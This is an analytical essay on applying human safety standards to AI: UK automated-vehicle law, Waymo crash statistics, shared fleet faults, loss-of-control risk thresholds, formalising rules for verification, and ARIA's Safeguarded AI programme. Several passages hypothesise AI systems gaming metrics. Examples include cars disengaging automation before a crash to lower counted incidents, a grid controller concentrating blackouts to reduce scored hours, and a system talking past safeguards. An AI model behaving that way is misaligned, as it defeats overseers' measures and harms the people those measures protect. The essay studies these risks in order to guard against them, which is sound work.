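British law deliberately compares self-driving vehicles with human drivers. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles that aims to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make the roads safer than they would otherwise be. According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human drivers.

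Parliament itself extended the benchmark from people to AI after a four-year review by the Law Commissions, the bodies that recommend legal reforms. A manufacturer that uses the benchmark therefore doesn't have to argue that a rule for people also suits machines.

The government's draft statement, published in June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), sets the safety level at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers and lists ten principles. Vehicles should, for example, obey traffic law, adapt to the weather, behave predictably and avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. The risk to each group matters because a fleet could halve deaths among car passengers and double them among cyclists, yet still reduce total deaths. RoSPA, a safety charity, warns that overall comparisons with human drivers can mask important differences.

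The draft contains no numerical target. The department says that showing a vehicle meets one would take far more driving than British trials can provide, that local crash records are unreliable, and that crash figures come too late to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle. It prefers behaviours that examiners can test in advance. Members of the public at six workshops also tended to describe careful driving by what drivers do, though they often found the phrase ambiguous. The Dutch vehicle authority is more specific. In its work on automated lane-keeping, it defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

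The British statement describes good driving but doesn't give a risk threshold that a GS AI developer can copy, so she has to choose a probability herself.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the UK government's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). In October, *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, from the technology trade association techUK, reported that the government would analyse the responses. Parliament has to approve the final text, and BIBA (2026), which represents insurance brokers, expects the text to reach Parliament in 2027. Passengers in London have been able to book self-driving taxis since 3 September, but with a safety driver behind the wheel. As of late October, Britain had no fully autonomous vehicles on its roads, according to Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In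 Britain?* (2026).

### What the crash records show

The best evidence on driverless cars comes from the United States, where Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The company reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas (about 3 instead of 58), and 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

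An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, found a smaller but still large difference. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving in the same places between 2021 and 2024. It reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

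Both comparisons use all human drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones, so they don't directly test the British benchmark. Waymo says it can't easily calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. A rough check is still possible. Suppose careful drivers cover 90% of the miles. Waymo's injury-crash rate is 18% of the average, so careful drivers would match it only if they were involved in about 16% of the crashes:

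0.90 × 0.18 ≈ 0.16

That seems unlikely, since careless drivers also crash into careful ones. Waymo's cars probably meet the British standard for ordinary crashes on the streets where they now drive.

This result does not support conclusions about driverless cars in general. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, and its main cities get little snow. Other companies publish no mileage for their driverless cars, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. *Rise of the machines*, the full IIHS study, limits its findings to the vehicles it examined and calls its method unsustainable as fleets grow, because researchers had to read and classify the crash reports. Raw crash counts cannot replace crash rates. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) found that Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in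 2025, but the company also put many more cars on the road.

### One system in place of many people

Crash records also provide very little information about the risk that most distinguishes an AI from a population of drivers. Drivers mostly make mistakes independently, but one bad update can affect every car that runs the same software. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) describe two forms of this problem in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. In a common mode failure, systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they share a software design. In a common cause failure, one underlying event, such as a flood, makes several systems fail at almost the same time.

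Suppose human drivers in a region cause 100 separate deaths a year. An AI fleet causes no separate deaths at all, but each year it has a 1 in 100 chance of a shared fault that kills 10,000 people:

100 × 1 = 100 deaths a year on average

1/100 × 10,000 = 100 deaths a year on average

With human drivers, 95% of years will have between about 80 and 120 deaths. With the AI fleet, 99 years in 100 will have no deaths, and the other will have one of the worst disasters in the country's history. The chance that the fleet gets through its first ten years without a death is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If it does, the regulator would probably believe by then that the fleet had made the roads perfectly safe, and might have let it replace the remaining human drivers.

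Many existing standards would not distinguish these cases. ISO 26262 gives the same severity rating, S3, to a fault that kills one person and a fault that kills 10,000. Britain's societal risk curve for transporting dangerous substances wouldn't distinguish them either, because both systems exceed it by a factor of 1,000.

One remedy is to split the fleet. Suppose ten companies each supply a tenth of the cars, and each company's software has a 1 in 100 chance per year of a fault that kills 1,000 people. The average is still 100 deaths a year, but a disaster that kills 10,000 would now require all ten companies' software to fail together, which will practically never happen if the faults are independent.

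Independence between redundant systems is hard to achieve. Schildbach cites research showing that separate teams who write the same program are likely to make the same errors. Shared errors can invalidate a safety calculation that relies on backups. If two systems each fail once in 1,000 demands, and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million. If a tenth of their failures have a shared cause, both will fail together about once in 10,000. ISO 26262 lets engineers build two redundant parts to lower safety integrity levels than a single part would need, but only if the parts are "sufficiently independent", which two copies of the same neural network clearly are not.

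A limit on errors per decision also allows more errors when an AI system makes decisions faster than people do. Suppose a standard allows control-room staff one serious error in 10,000 decisions. Staff who make 100 decisions a day can make one such error every 100 days. A grid controller that makes a decision every second can make more than eight a day and still comply. Each error may be smaller, but a supervisor will have less time to notice it and stop the next.

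A failure rate describes faults that occur at random, so it doesn't account for attackers, who can choose when and where to cause them. If a car misreads one street sign in a billion, random driving may never expose the fault, but somebody who discovers which sign causes it can print thousands of copies. Human drivers can be fooled too, but the same sign wouldn't fool every driver in the country.

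ISO 26262 doesn't cover security, and the draft British principles leave out cyber resilience because the government plans to deal with it elsewhere in the rules. Clinch and Chamberlayne criticise this omission in their law firm's response, *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*. techUK supports a narrow statement but wants the government to publish a map of where it handles each public concern, so that people don't mistake an omission for a lack of protection. A developer who borrowed only the ten principles would make that mistake.

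Finally, an optimised system may search for gaps in a rule that human operators never thought to exploit. IIHS reasonably didn't count crashes in which the automation wasn't engaged. If a company trained its cars to minimise that count, they could learn to switch the automation off a second before an unavoidable impact. That would lower the count without making the cars any safer. Human drivers can't switch themselves off before a crash, so anyone writing a standard for them had no reason to close this gap. A regulator could count every crash within half a minute of a handover, but it would first have to anticipate the behaviour.

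Standards written for human operators can still be useful for AI. But applying the same standard to a replacement, which seemed fair when one operator replaced another, is no longer equal treatment when one system replaces thousands of operators.

### How safe should an AI have to be?

The Law Commissions consulted on three levels of safety for self-driving cars: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. All respondents wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer.

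The main argument for holding driverless cars only to a human standard is that a stricter one would delay their use. *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, a statement from the GHSA, the association of US state road-safety officials, criticises people for expecting driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. The British government argues that requiring more than careful and competent driving would slow authorisation and postpone the benefits. It would also go beyond a planned United Nations regulation that uses the same human benchmark.

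Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year on roads where driverless cars could replace them. The driverless cars available today would halve that number, and better ones, due in three years, would cut it by 80%. If the regulator bans today's cars until the better ones arrive, 1,500 more people will die over those three years than if it had allowed them.

The answer changes if approval removes the pressure to improve. If the regulator approves today's cars and companies then never build the better ones, there will be 300 more road deaths a year from the fourth year onwards than there would have been under the ban. After five such years, the ban would have prevented as many deaths as it caused. The case for setting the standard at the human level therefore depends on whether companies keep improving their cars after approval, which a regulator can influence by tightening the limit on a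 published timetable.

Those who favour the best achievable level say that human ability shouldn't determine what we require of a machine. An AI doesn't get tired or drunk, and some respondents to the British government's call for evidence thought a careful human was an unambitious standard for it. An earlier proposal for the careful and competent level was supported by 56% of respondents and opposed by 39%. A DG Cities survey cited by the Department for Transport found that a higher level could make the public significantly more supportive of self-driving cars.

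Industry respondents objected that nobody had defined or measured a level above careful and competent. Waymo's own research weakens that objection, because it compares its cars' collision avoidance with that of a modelled driver who is unimpaired and always watching the danger, which no real person manages all the time. A better objection is that whichever company is ahead sets the best achievable level. If every car had to match the leader's, a rival might have to keep cars ten times safer than human drivers off the road, and the leader would have less competition and perhaps less reason to improve.

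The strongest reason for a limit stricter than both human performance and the best achievable level is that vehicles in a fleet can share a fault. Human drivers offer no useful comparison, because no driver's mistake kills 10,000 people. The best achievable level doesn't help much either, because it permits any risk that nobody yet knows how to reduce. On this argument, a fleet should not operate unless someone can show that its chance of causing a disaster is low enough, even if it is the best fleet anyone can build.

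This strictness can also keep out cars that would save lives on average. If the cars that halve 1,000 deaths also carry the 1 in 100 chance of a disaster, they cause 600 deaths a year on average, still 400 fewer than human drivers. Anyone who would keep them off the road has to think one huge accident is so much worse than many small ones that avoiding the risk is worth 400 more deaths a year.

Regulators should probably set separate limits for ordinary crashes and shared faults. For ordinary crashes, requiring AI drivers to be as safe as human drivers and to keep improving would save lives soon. Shared faults need a separate limit, which regulators can't get from a standard for human drivers. Strict limits are easier to justify for the grid, because the present control room can keep running while the developer of an AI controller gathers evidence, and the delay mostly costs money.

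### Harms without a standard

Driverless cars replace human drivers, but no industry has a standard for a general-purpose AI system that escapes its developers' control, because nothing like it has happened before. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, Behrens and Özcan look for lessons in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In all four, governments commonly define the acceptable risk and companies must show that they stay within it. Behrens and Özcan found that companies developing advanced AI mostly govern themselves, with vaguely defined warning signs and responses.

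The report borrows a division of labour rather than a numerical risk limit, which is wise because the limits differ even within one industry. It gives the limit on the risk of reactor core damage as 1 in 10,000 a year in the United States and 1 in 100,000 in France. It also notes that countries often introduced thresholds only after a disaster. The United States, for example, passed its law on the safety of federal dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed. If people lost control of an AI system, there might be nobody left to introduce a threshold afterwards.

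*Affirmative safety* goes further and suggests illustrative figures, including an acceptable risk of 1 in 100,000 that AI systems escape human control, "potentially leading to human extinction". It doesn't specify a time period. If the figure is yearly and the outcome is extinction, everyone on Earth would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying this way each year. That is twenty times the NRC's goal for prompt deaths among a reactor's neighbours, and ten times the top of HSE's broadly acceptable region. A figure that sounds as strict as nuclear safety standards would therefore allow much more risk per person, even without giving extra weight to the loss of all future generations.

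The paper also describes an international scale for failures in electronic safety systems. Its highest category, "catastrophic", applies once several people die, so a bus crash and the end of humanity would get the same label. There was no reason to distinguish the two for electronic safety systems, but a developer who used the scale for a general-purpose AI would have no way to do so.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung say they think a limit on risk is more principled than a limit on what a model can do, but much harder to check. They therefore advise companies to choose acceptable risk levels first, use them to set capability limits, and rely mainly on the capability limits when making decisions. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to choose the risk levels. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, leaves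 more of the choice to companies. Signatories must address the risk of loss of control, but they write their own criteria for what is acceptable.

McDermid and colleagues explain why general-purpose AI is hard for safety engineers to assess. Engineers traditionally judge a product's safety in the setting where people will use it. A humanoid robot in a care home may bump into frail residents, while the same robot in a factory mainly endangers maintenance workers, so the two settings need different precautions. Carmakers sometimes assess a part without knowing its final use, but McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for an electric motor that might drive one wheel or two. A general-purpose AI has far more possible uses than a motor.

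They also discuss a Google DeepMind safety framework, which at one level of protection called for a case that incidents would stay below a prescribed number. For harms this severe, they write, any number above zero seems highly undesirable. They suggest counting how often a safeguard has to step in, because several safeguards would have to fail before anyone came to harm. Engineers can observe these interventions, as they can observe near misses in aviation. But this approach works only if the safeguards fail independently, and a system that can talk its way past one may be able to talk its way past them all.

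### Evidence that would decide it

For ordinary road crashes, researchers mostly need better records. If every company had to publish its driverless mileage, researchers could compare fleets. With an estimate of how far attentive, sober people drive, they could also test the "careful and competent" benchmark directly.

Mileage can't show how much risk comes from faults shared across a fleet. To be 95% confident that a fleet-wide disaster happens less than once in 100 years, a regulator would have to watch for about 300 years without seeing one. Waymo has offered driverless rides to the public since 2020. If the risk of such a disaster were 1 in 100 a year, the company would have had a 94% chance of seeing none by now.

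A regulator could learn more by measuring how often different companies' systems fail in the same situations. It could collect situations in which one company's cars made a serious mistake, and test the other companies' software on them in simulation. If the other software usually avoided the mistake, a mixed fleet would behave somewhat like a population of separate drivers, and a limit from the human standard would fit it fairly well. If it mostly made the same mistake, splitting the fleet among companies would achieve little. The regulator could also require companies to release each update to a few cars first, and check whether this catches faults before they spread.

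There is no comparable test for loss of control, but researchers could find out whether a threshold would be useful yet. Several independent teams could estimate the probability of losing control of the same system, using the same definition and time period. If their estimates agreed to within a factor of ten, a public body could reasonably debate whether 1 in 100,000 was low enough. If the estimates ranged from 1 in 10 to 1 in a billion, a company could pass or fail the same threshold depending on which team it hired.

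## Whether a standard keeps its meaning when written as a formal specification

Even if every team measured risk the same way, a controller could pass or fail depending on who translated the standard into mathematics. The last premise of the strong view is that the formal specification has the same meaning as the standard. A verifier can't check this because it works only with the formula.

Some rules, such as a limit on how often the grid frequency may drop below 49.2 hertz, are nearly formulas already. Most standards also contain much that is harder to translate.

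### Rules about how to work

Many safety standards specify how developers must work without specifying the outcome. DO-178C, the guidance that aviation regulators accept for aircraft software, sets objectives for planning, writing, reviewing and testing code, with more objectives for software whose failure would do more harm. For the most critical software, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. DO-178C doesn't set a maximum probability of failure for the finished software.

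A GS AI specification applies only to the finished program and its effects, so it can't express a rule about how the program is developed. Suppose two teams write exactly the same program, one with all the reviews that DO-178C requires and the other with none. Both programs satisfy the same specifications, even though only the first team has complied with DO-178C.

The developer could instead prove an outcome, such as at most one failure in a billion flight hours. That might well be safer, since the process is only a way to get reliable software. But she would have to choose the number, because DO-178C attaches no failure rates to its levels. She would also lose the reviewers, who can ask whether a requirement makes sense, while a verifier checks only that the software meets it. A reviewer might have asked, for example, why MCAS, the software on the Boeing 737 MAX, relied on a single sensor.

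### Words that need a judge

German traffic law requires drivers to keep a distance that is generally "large enough" to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025), which describes a system for checking an AI driver's decisions, turns this into a formula. In its usual form, the gap *d* must satisfy:

d ≥ v·t + v²/2a − u²/2b

Here *v* is the car's speed, *u* is the speed of the car ahead, *t* is the reaction time, and *a* and *b* are how hard the car and the one ahead can brake. If both are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), and the following car can brake at 8 metres per second squared and the car ahead at 10, the following car needs a gap of about 20 metres if it reacts in 0.3 seconds. It needs about 41 metres if it reacts in one second.

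The rule doesn't give values for *t*, *a* or *b*, so the engineer has to choose them in advance, whereas a judge can consider the rain and the worn tyres after a crash. The formula also omits the word "generally" and whatever exceptions it allowed. Britain's "reasonably practicable" is even harder to formalise, because it requires a cost-benefit test with a factor that the courts have never fixed.

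The engineer could avoid choosing numbers by training a neural network to recognise a safe distance. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of writing specifications from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (one that would encode everything people might want), and put formulas that use such networks at level 4. The proof would then depend on how the network had learned to apply the words "safe distance", which nobody could learn from reading the specification.

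### What courts and officials add

*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) lists twenty rules from court decisions about the solid white line on German roads. A driver may cross the line in exceptional cases. A vehicle's load must not stick out over it unless the load is properly stowed, would otherwise endanger traffic on the right, and doesn't endanger oncoming traffic. A pedestrian crossing the road may trust that no vehicle will come from the left in the oncoming lane. A developer who formalised only the line's obvious meaning, "do not cross", would miss nearly all of these rules.

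Courts sometimes supply the number that a statute lacks. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025) describes a system that formalises Chinese criminal statutes together with judicial interpretations, including one by the Supreme People's Court that sets quantity thresholds for sentencing drug offences. Adding these interpretations makes the formal translation easier and more faithful.

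Waivers can make a rule looser than its text. Congress exempted two versions of the 737 MAX from an Act's deadline for modern crew alerts, so a formal specification copied from the original text would have rejected planes that regulators were allowed to certify.

British officials have made the three-hour electricity standard stricter in practice. According to DESNZ's expert panel, the regulations only require NESO to "have regard to" the standard and the minister to "take into account" the same figure. The minister confirms having done so in DESNZ's *Security of Electricity Supply* (2026), a letter to NESO dated 14 July. NESO's *Winter Outlook 2026-27* forecasts less than 0.1 hours of shortfall for this winter. A developer who treats three hours as the limit would follow the text faithfully but allow at least thirty times the shortfall that officials now plan for.

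### Three hours as a formula

The government meant the three-hour standard for people who decide how much capacity to buy, but a grid controller can't build a power station. For this example, suppose the world model contains whatever capacity has been bought at auction, and the controller decides when to use batteries, lower the voltage or disconnect customers.

The developer first has to decide what counts as an hour of shortage. Under British law, an hour counts if the operator has to take mitigating steps, whereas the more usual definition requires customers to be disconnected. DESNZ's panel notes that the government apparently used the cost of disconnections to value lost supply, although the hours it counts include milder events.

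Let H be the number of hours of shortage in one modelled year, by the British definition. The literal translation of the standard is:

E[H] ≤ 3

A controller that causes three hours of shortage every year passes. So does one that causes none for nine years and 30 hours in the tenth:

(9 × 0 + 1 × 30) / 10 = 3

A household can get through three hours without power using candles and a blanket, but thirty hours without power in one cold week could spoil its food and outlast the backup battery on a patient's ventilator.

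H also leaves out the depth of a shortage. If supply is 1 gigawatt short for three hours, 3 gigawatt-hours of demand go unmet. If it is 10 gigawatts short for the same three hours, 30 gigawatt-hours go unmet, but H is three in both cases.

H also doesn't depend on who loses power. Suppose that demand is 50 gigawatts, supply is 1 gigawatt short for three hours a year, and the controller covers the whole gap by disconnecting 2% of customers. If it rotates the cuts evenly, each customer loses power for an average of 0.06 hours (less than four minutes) a year. If it always disconnects the same 2%, they lose power for three hours a year and everyone else is unaffected. Britain has separate emergency rules for planned disconnections, but a developer who copies only the three-hour figure leaves those rules out of the specification.

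She could add limits to deal with these problems. Let U be the demand that goes unmet in a year, in gigawatt-hours, and let Cᵢ be the number of hours for which customer *i* is cut off. Three possible specifications are:

| Specification | In words | Value choice |
|---|---|---|
| E[H] ≤ 3 | Shortages last no more than three hours in an average year | Every hour counts equally, however deep the shortage and whoever loses power |
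| E[H] ≤ 3 and P(U > 10) ≤ 1/50 | In addition, more than 10 gigawatt-hours go unmet in at most one year in 50 | How bad a year has to be to need its own limit, and how rare it should be |
| E[H] ≤ 3 and E[Cᵢ] ≤ cᵢ for every *i* | In addition, each customer's average time without power stays below a limit | Whether everyone gets the same limit or some people get more protection |

The limit on bad years rules out a 30-hour shortage of 1 gigawatt once a decade, because 30 gigawatt-hours would go unmet in one year out of ten. It also rules out three hours of 10-gigawatt shortages every year. But it allows the controller to cut off the same people each time. A limit of 0.1 hours per customer would prevent that, and the developer could set a stricter one for the ventilator patient. On its own, though, the limit per customer allows the 30-hour shortage as long as the controller shares out the cuts.

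Both longer specifications include the literal one, so neither weakens the standard, but they add requirements that cost money and that no minister has approved. DESNZ's *Exploring Reliability Standard Metrics in a Net Zero Transition* (2023), a study by the consultancies Frontier Economics and LCP Delta, models the grid up to 2034 with the average fixed at three hours a year. In one scenario, the typical shortage lengthens from about three hours to more than five. Keeping it at three would take another 7 gigawatts of capacity by 2034, at an extra cost of £343 million that year. In the other scenario, the typical length barely changes.

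Australia instead uses a measure of unmet energy, and Belgium adds a limit on very rare but extreme shortages. A developer who added either to the British standard might improve it, but she would no longer be merely translating it.

### When a controller aims at the number

The literal formula has a further problem, which appears only when a capable system tries to satisfy it. Goodhart's law is often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Dalrymple and colleagues apply it to specifications that use an easily measured proxy in place of harm. The proxy may track harm well in normal situations but stop tracking it when a system optimises for the proxy.

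Suppose that supply will be 2 gigawatts short for four hours one winter evening, and batteries hold 6 gigawatt-hours. A human operator might spread the batteries' energy over the whole evening. That leaves a gap of half a gigawatt, which, let us assume, she can close by lowering the voltage slightly, so nobody loses power. A controller that minimises H would cover the first three hours completely and let the fourth fail:

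Spread out: 4 hours × 0.5 gigawatts = 2 gigawatt-hours, H = 4

Concentrated: 1 hour × 2 gigawatts = 2 gigawatt-hours, H = 1

The controller gets the better score by disconnecting customers. The limit on bad years wouldn't help, because U is the same either way, but the disconnections would count toward the limit per customer. Hours of shortage were a reasonable proxy for hardship while planners used them to decide how much capacity to buy and operators concentrated on maintaining supply.

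Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, to relieve the pressure to optimise. A threshold does this to some extent. If the limit is three hours of shortages, a controller averaging 2.9 gains nothing by reaching 2.8. But if the developer also tells the controller to save money, concentrating shortages may be the cheapest way to stay under the limit. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate when the system it constrains is good at optimising.

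### What happened with traffic law

Researchers have worked on these problems for years with road rules. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) surveys attempts to write such rules in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. In one example, a car that meets a red light must eventually stop before the intersection. Metric temporal logic adds time limits. Researchers have written German motorway rules on following distance and overtaking in such logics, and a program can then check whether a car complied and by how much.

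Rules also conflict. A driver may have to cross a solid line to avoid a cyclist, and under a plain list of prohibitions every option might be illegal. Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed "rulebooks" in 2019 to deal with this, and Dalrymple and colleagues use one in their example of a self-driving car. A rulebook includes a score for how badly a behaviour breaks each rule, and it ranks the rules by priority. The people who write it can leave two rules unranked relative to each other if they don't want to put either first.

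A rulebook makes value choices easy to find, but ranking rules in strict order can be crude. If avoiding pedestrians always outranks making progress, a car might crawl past every parked van to reduce a tiny risk of hitting someone, whereas a human driver balances the two without stating how.

*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, an essay defending GS AI, favours Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules under which a car is safe if it doesn't cause crashes. The guarantee assumes, among other things, that no pedestrian jumps out in front of the car away from a crossing. The essay is right that no car can be guaranteed to avoid every negligent or malicious road user. But Britain's benchmark is a careful and competent driver, who slows down beside a playground because children do run out. A developer who relied only on the assumption about pedestrians would have no reason to make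 her car slow down there.

### How well AI translates rules

Experts wrote most of these formulas by hand, which is slow. AI can do it much faster, but recent tests found many errors.

Zin and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to translate their twenty German rules into Prolog, a logic programming language, then judged the results by hand. The model got 60% right when it worked from ordinary language and examples, and 75% when the prompt made it identify who must do what and then describe the road scene before writing the rule. In one failed attempt, it changed an "or" to an "and". It also tended to turn vague phrases into labels such as "safe distance" without defining a safe distance, which preserves the law's meaning but leaves a
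 verifier with nothing it can use.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tested 150 Texas traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules. An AI model translated each rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again, and a solver checked whether the two formulas were equivalent. At first, between 45% and 67% of the rules passed, depending on the model and the type of rule. After the model tried to find and repair the faulty step, 79% to 86% passed. When a model from a second company looked for the fault instead, up to 95% passed.

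A formula that passes may still be unfaithful, because if the first translation drops a condition, the English version will probably lack it too. One author examined 25 formulas without knowing which had passed, and found a detail wrong in one of the 14 that passed and three of the 11 that failed. The result is encouraging, though the sample is small and the judge wasn't independent. Amrollahi and colleagues warn that even formulas that pass shouldn't be used in safety-critical systems unless an independent expert has reviewed them.

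The hardest errors to fix come from what people leave unsaid. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) relabelled 400 examples from real confidentiality agreements by strict logic. In 89 of them, a conclusion that earlier annotators had drawn did not follow from the text. One contract covered information "regardless of the way or form" of its disclosure. Most readers would take that to include speech, but someone has to add that assumption before a solver can use it.

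AI models added assumptions too, including some with no basis in the contract. When a solver worked from the models' formulas, its answers were wrong about 25% of the time with the best model and 63% with the worst. The models also often presented their own guesses as the solver's results. A GS AI developer can prevent this by running the solver herself, but would still have to find the invented assumptions.

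Newer models probably make fewer mistakes than the ones in these tests. But in Wang and colleagues' study, two human annotators trained in formal reasoning agreed on only 81% of the labels. When a text is ambiguous, even a better model can't recover a single correct meaning from it.

### Disagreements that people can see

Formalising a standard also exposes hidden disagreements, which is the best argument for doing it. People can agree on "three hours" for years without noticing that they disagree about whether it allows 30 hours once a decade. The disagreement becomes obvious once someone writes down two formulas and finds a controller that satisfies only one. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help by generating cases in which two candidate specifications differ.

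In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine AI models formalise ten provisions of EU law, then used a solver to find cases on which any two versions gave different answers. Of the 304 pairs similar enough to compare, about half gave different answers on at least one case. Another AI model then rewrote selected cases as short stories that a lawyer could judge.

One story concerned a system that police would use to sort people by race from their faces. The system was illegal under four models' versions of Article 5 of the EU's AI Act and legal under the other four. The versions differed over an exception that mentions law enforcement. Four exempted any police use, while the other four exempted it only if the police had obtained the data lawfully. Vernie and Grabmair found a similar dispute between the European Commission's guidelines and civil-society groups.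 A developer who used only one of these models would have taken a side without knowing there was a dispute.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes this danger in court. When the American judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", he assumed that there was one correct answer and that the model could give it. Formalisation therefore exposes ambiguity only if somebody compares several versions and publishes the differences. Ambiguity is harder to notice in a single formula than in the original wording, because readers who see the word "reasonable" at least know that they will have to use judgement.

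Some differences are plain mistakes. In a case about a gym contract, one model required both of two conditions when the law required only one. The method also can't reveal an error that every version shares. But the solver reduces a long document to a few questions that people can answer. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest having the solver find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change a result and a lawyer decide whether to accept them. For the grid, the question might be whether one 30-hour shortage per decade complies with the standard, which the ventilator patient could answer without reading any formal logic.

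### Putting a translation to the test

Regulators could test whether the three-hour standard keeps its meaning when formalised. Several teams, using different AI models, would each write a formal specification of it without seeing the others' work. A solver would find cases on which the specifications disagreed, and officials who apply the standard would decide those cases without knowing which specification gave which answer. If a specification's answers matched the officials' decisions about as often as the officials' decisions matched each other, it would have kept the standard's meaning as well as a human reader does. Where the officials disagreed, the standard would have no settled meaning, and the government would have to choose one.

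The officials should also judge a random sample of the cases on which all the specifications agree, because any errors they share would be among these cases. To be 95% confident that a specification gives the wrong answer in fewer than one in 20 of these cases, the officials would need to check 59 and find no mistakes.

That figure applies only to cases like those in the sample, and an optimiser will search for unusual ones. The developer should therefore also let a controller optimise as hard as it can against the specification, and show the officials the years it produces. If they judged a year of short, deep blackouts to be a breach of the standard, the premise would fail for that controller, even if its specification had passed every ordinary case.

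## What follows for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Officials can tell a developer what a standard means only if somebody gives them that job. ARIA has committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, and it planned from the start to involve people outside engineering in decisions about acceptable risk. It has since paid for research on how to involve them, but it has dropped its plans for the organisation that was supposed to act on the findings.

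### The sociotechnical gate

In the programme's first thesis, in 2024, Dalrymple proposed a "sociotechnical gate". Diverse groups of stakeholders would deliberate about acceptable risks and safety specifications, and decide whether each new deployment, release or publication went ahead. A diagram in the thesis shows stakeholders discussing risks and benefits with an AI model, which would then propose changes to the mathematical specification. Human reviewers would check every change.

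The gate was meant to ensure that expected benefits exceeded expected risks, which is a contestable test. A grid controller that saved 20 million households £10 a year each could pass it even if it cut off the ventilator patient's power every winter, because £200 million a year outweighs almost any price that officials put on one life. HSE's framework would prevent this by limiting each person's risk before anyone weighed the costs.

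Dalrymple first put the gate inside the programme's machine-learning strand, for which ARIA planned to fund a single organisation. In a later edition of the thesis, he moved the gate to a strand called sociotechnical integration, because he expected several academic groups to do the work in the open. This made the people studying acceptable risk more independent of the people building the AI, but also further from the decision to deploy.

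The order of the funding calls didn't help, because teams were proposing what to specify before ARIA had asked anybody to work out how the public should choose. In August 2024, ARIA invited proposals for applications and told teams to draft models and specifications by hand or identify existing ones, so teams could inherit a specification from the beginning. That call closed on 2 October, and the call for sociotechnical research opened on 15 October. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) gives the number of application teams as nine.

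In its applications call, ARIA made one value choice openly, which was that specifications for vaccine and drug supply chains should be "informed by public-health outcomes rather than by profits". Otherwise, it mostly told product developers to learn what their customers needed. ARIA reports that one team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains. These people know how shortages happen, but patients suffer the harm and may want larger stocks than the industry thinks worth paying for.

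### What the sociotechnical projects have produced

ARIA offered £3.4 million for sociotechnical projects lasting up to 18 months. Its questions included how to find out which societal risk curves the public would support and how to adapt such curves to high-stakes AI. Three of the six teams it chose deal directly with where a specification's values come from. Cullen O'Keefe's team is working on law-following AI, Aviv Ovadya's on deliberative specifications, and Markus Brill's on combining people's safety preferences. The other three work on formal models of society, the governance of organisations that develop advanced AI, and ways to verify a system without exposing private information.

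The proceedings of O'Keefe's 2025 workshop contain experts' arguments for basing AI constraints on law, but no evidence about which risks people would accept.

Ovadya had earlier helped to develop the Democracy Levels Framework. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) says the framework distinguishes levels of participation, from minimal consultation to substantive collective control. A developer could use these levels to report how much influence the public had over a limit. For example, inviting bill-payers to comment on "once in 23 years" is consultation, while letting a panel of them choose the figure is much closer to control.

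Brill's project has produced a mathematical method for deciding which options a society should allow (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026, *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*). Each person scores every option and says which ones she accepts. An option can fail because too few people accept it, because it disproportionately disadvantages a united minority, or because a clearly better option exists.

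The protection for minorities is the part that matters most to the ventilator patient. Suppose 100 people consider ten possible limits on blackouts. Twenty of them rely on medical equipment at home, reject the laxest limits and agree on how to rank all ten. The other 80 accept every limit. A simple majority rule would allow all ten. Dong and colleagues prefer a rule they call the approval-weighted veto core, under which a group can block an option that all its members reject if:

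size of group / number of people who accept the option > 1 − share of options that the whole group prefers to it

For the twenty patients, the left side is 20/80, or 0.25. They prefer nine of the ten limits to the laxest one, so the right side is 0.1 and they can block that limit. They can also block the second laxest, where the right side is 0.2, but not the third laxest, where it is 0.3.

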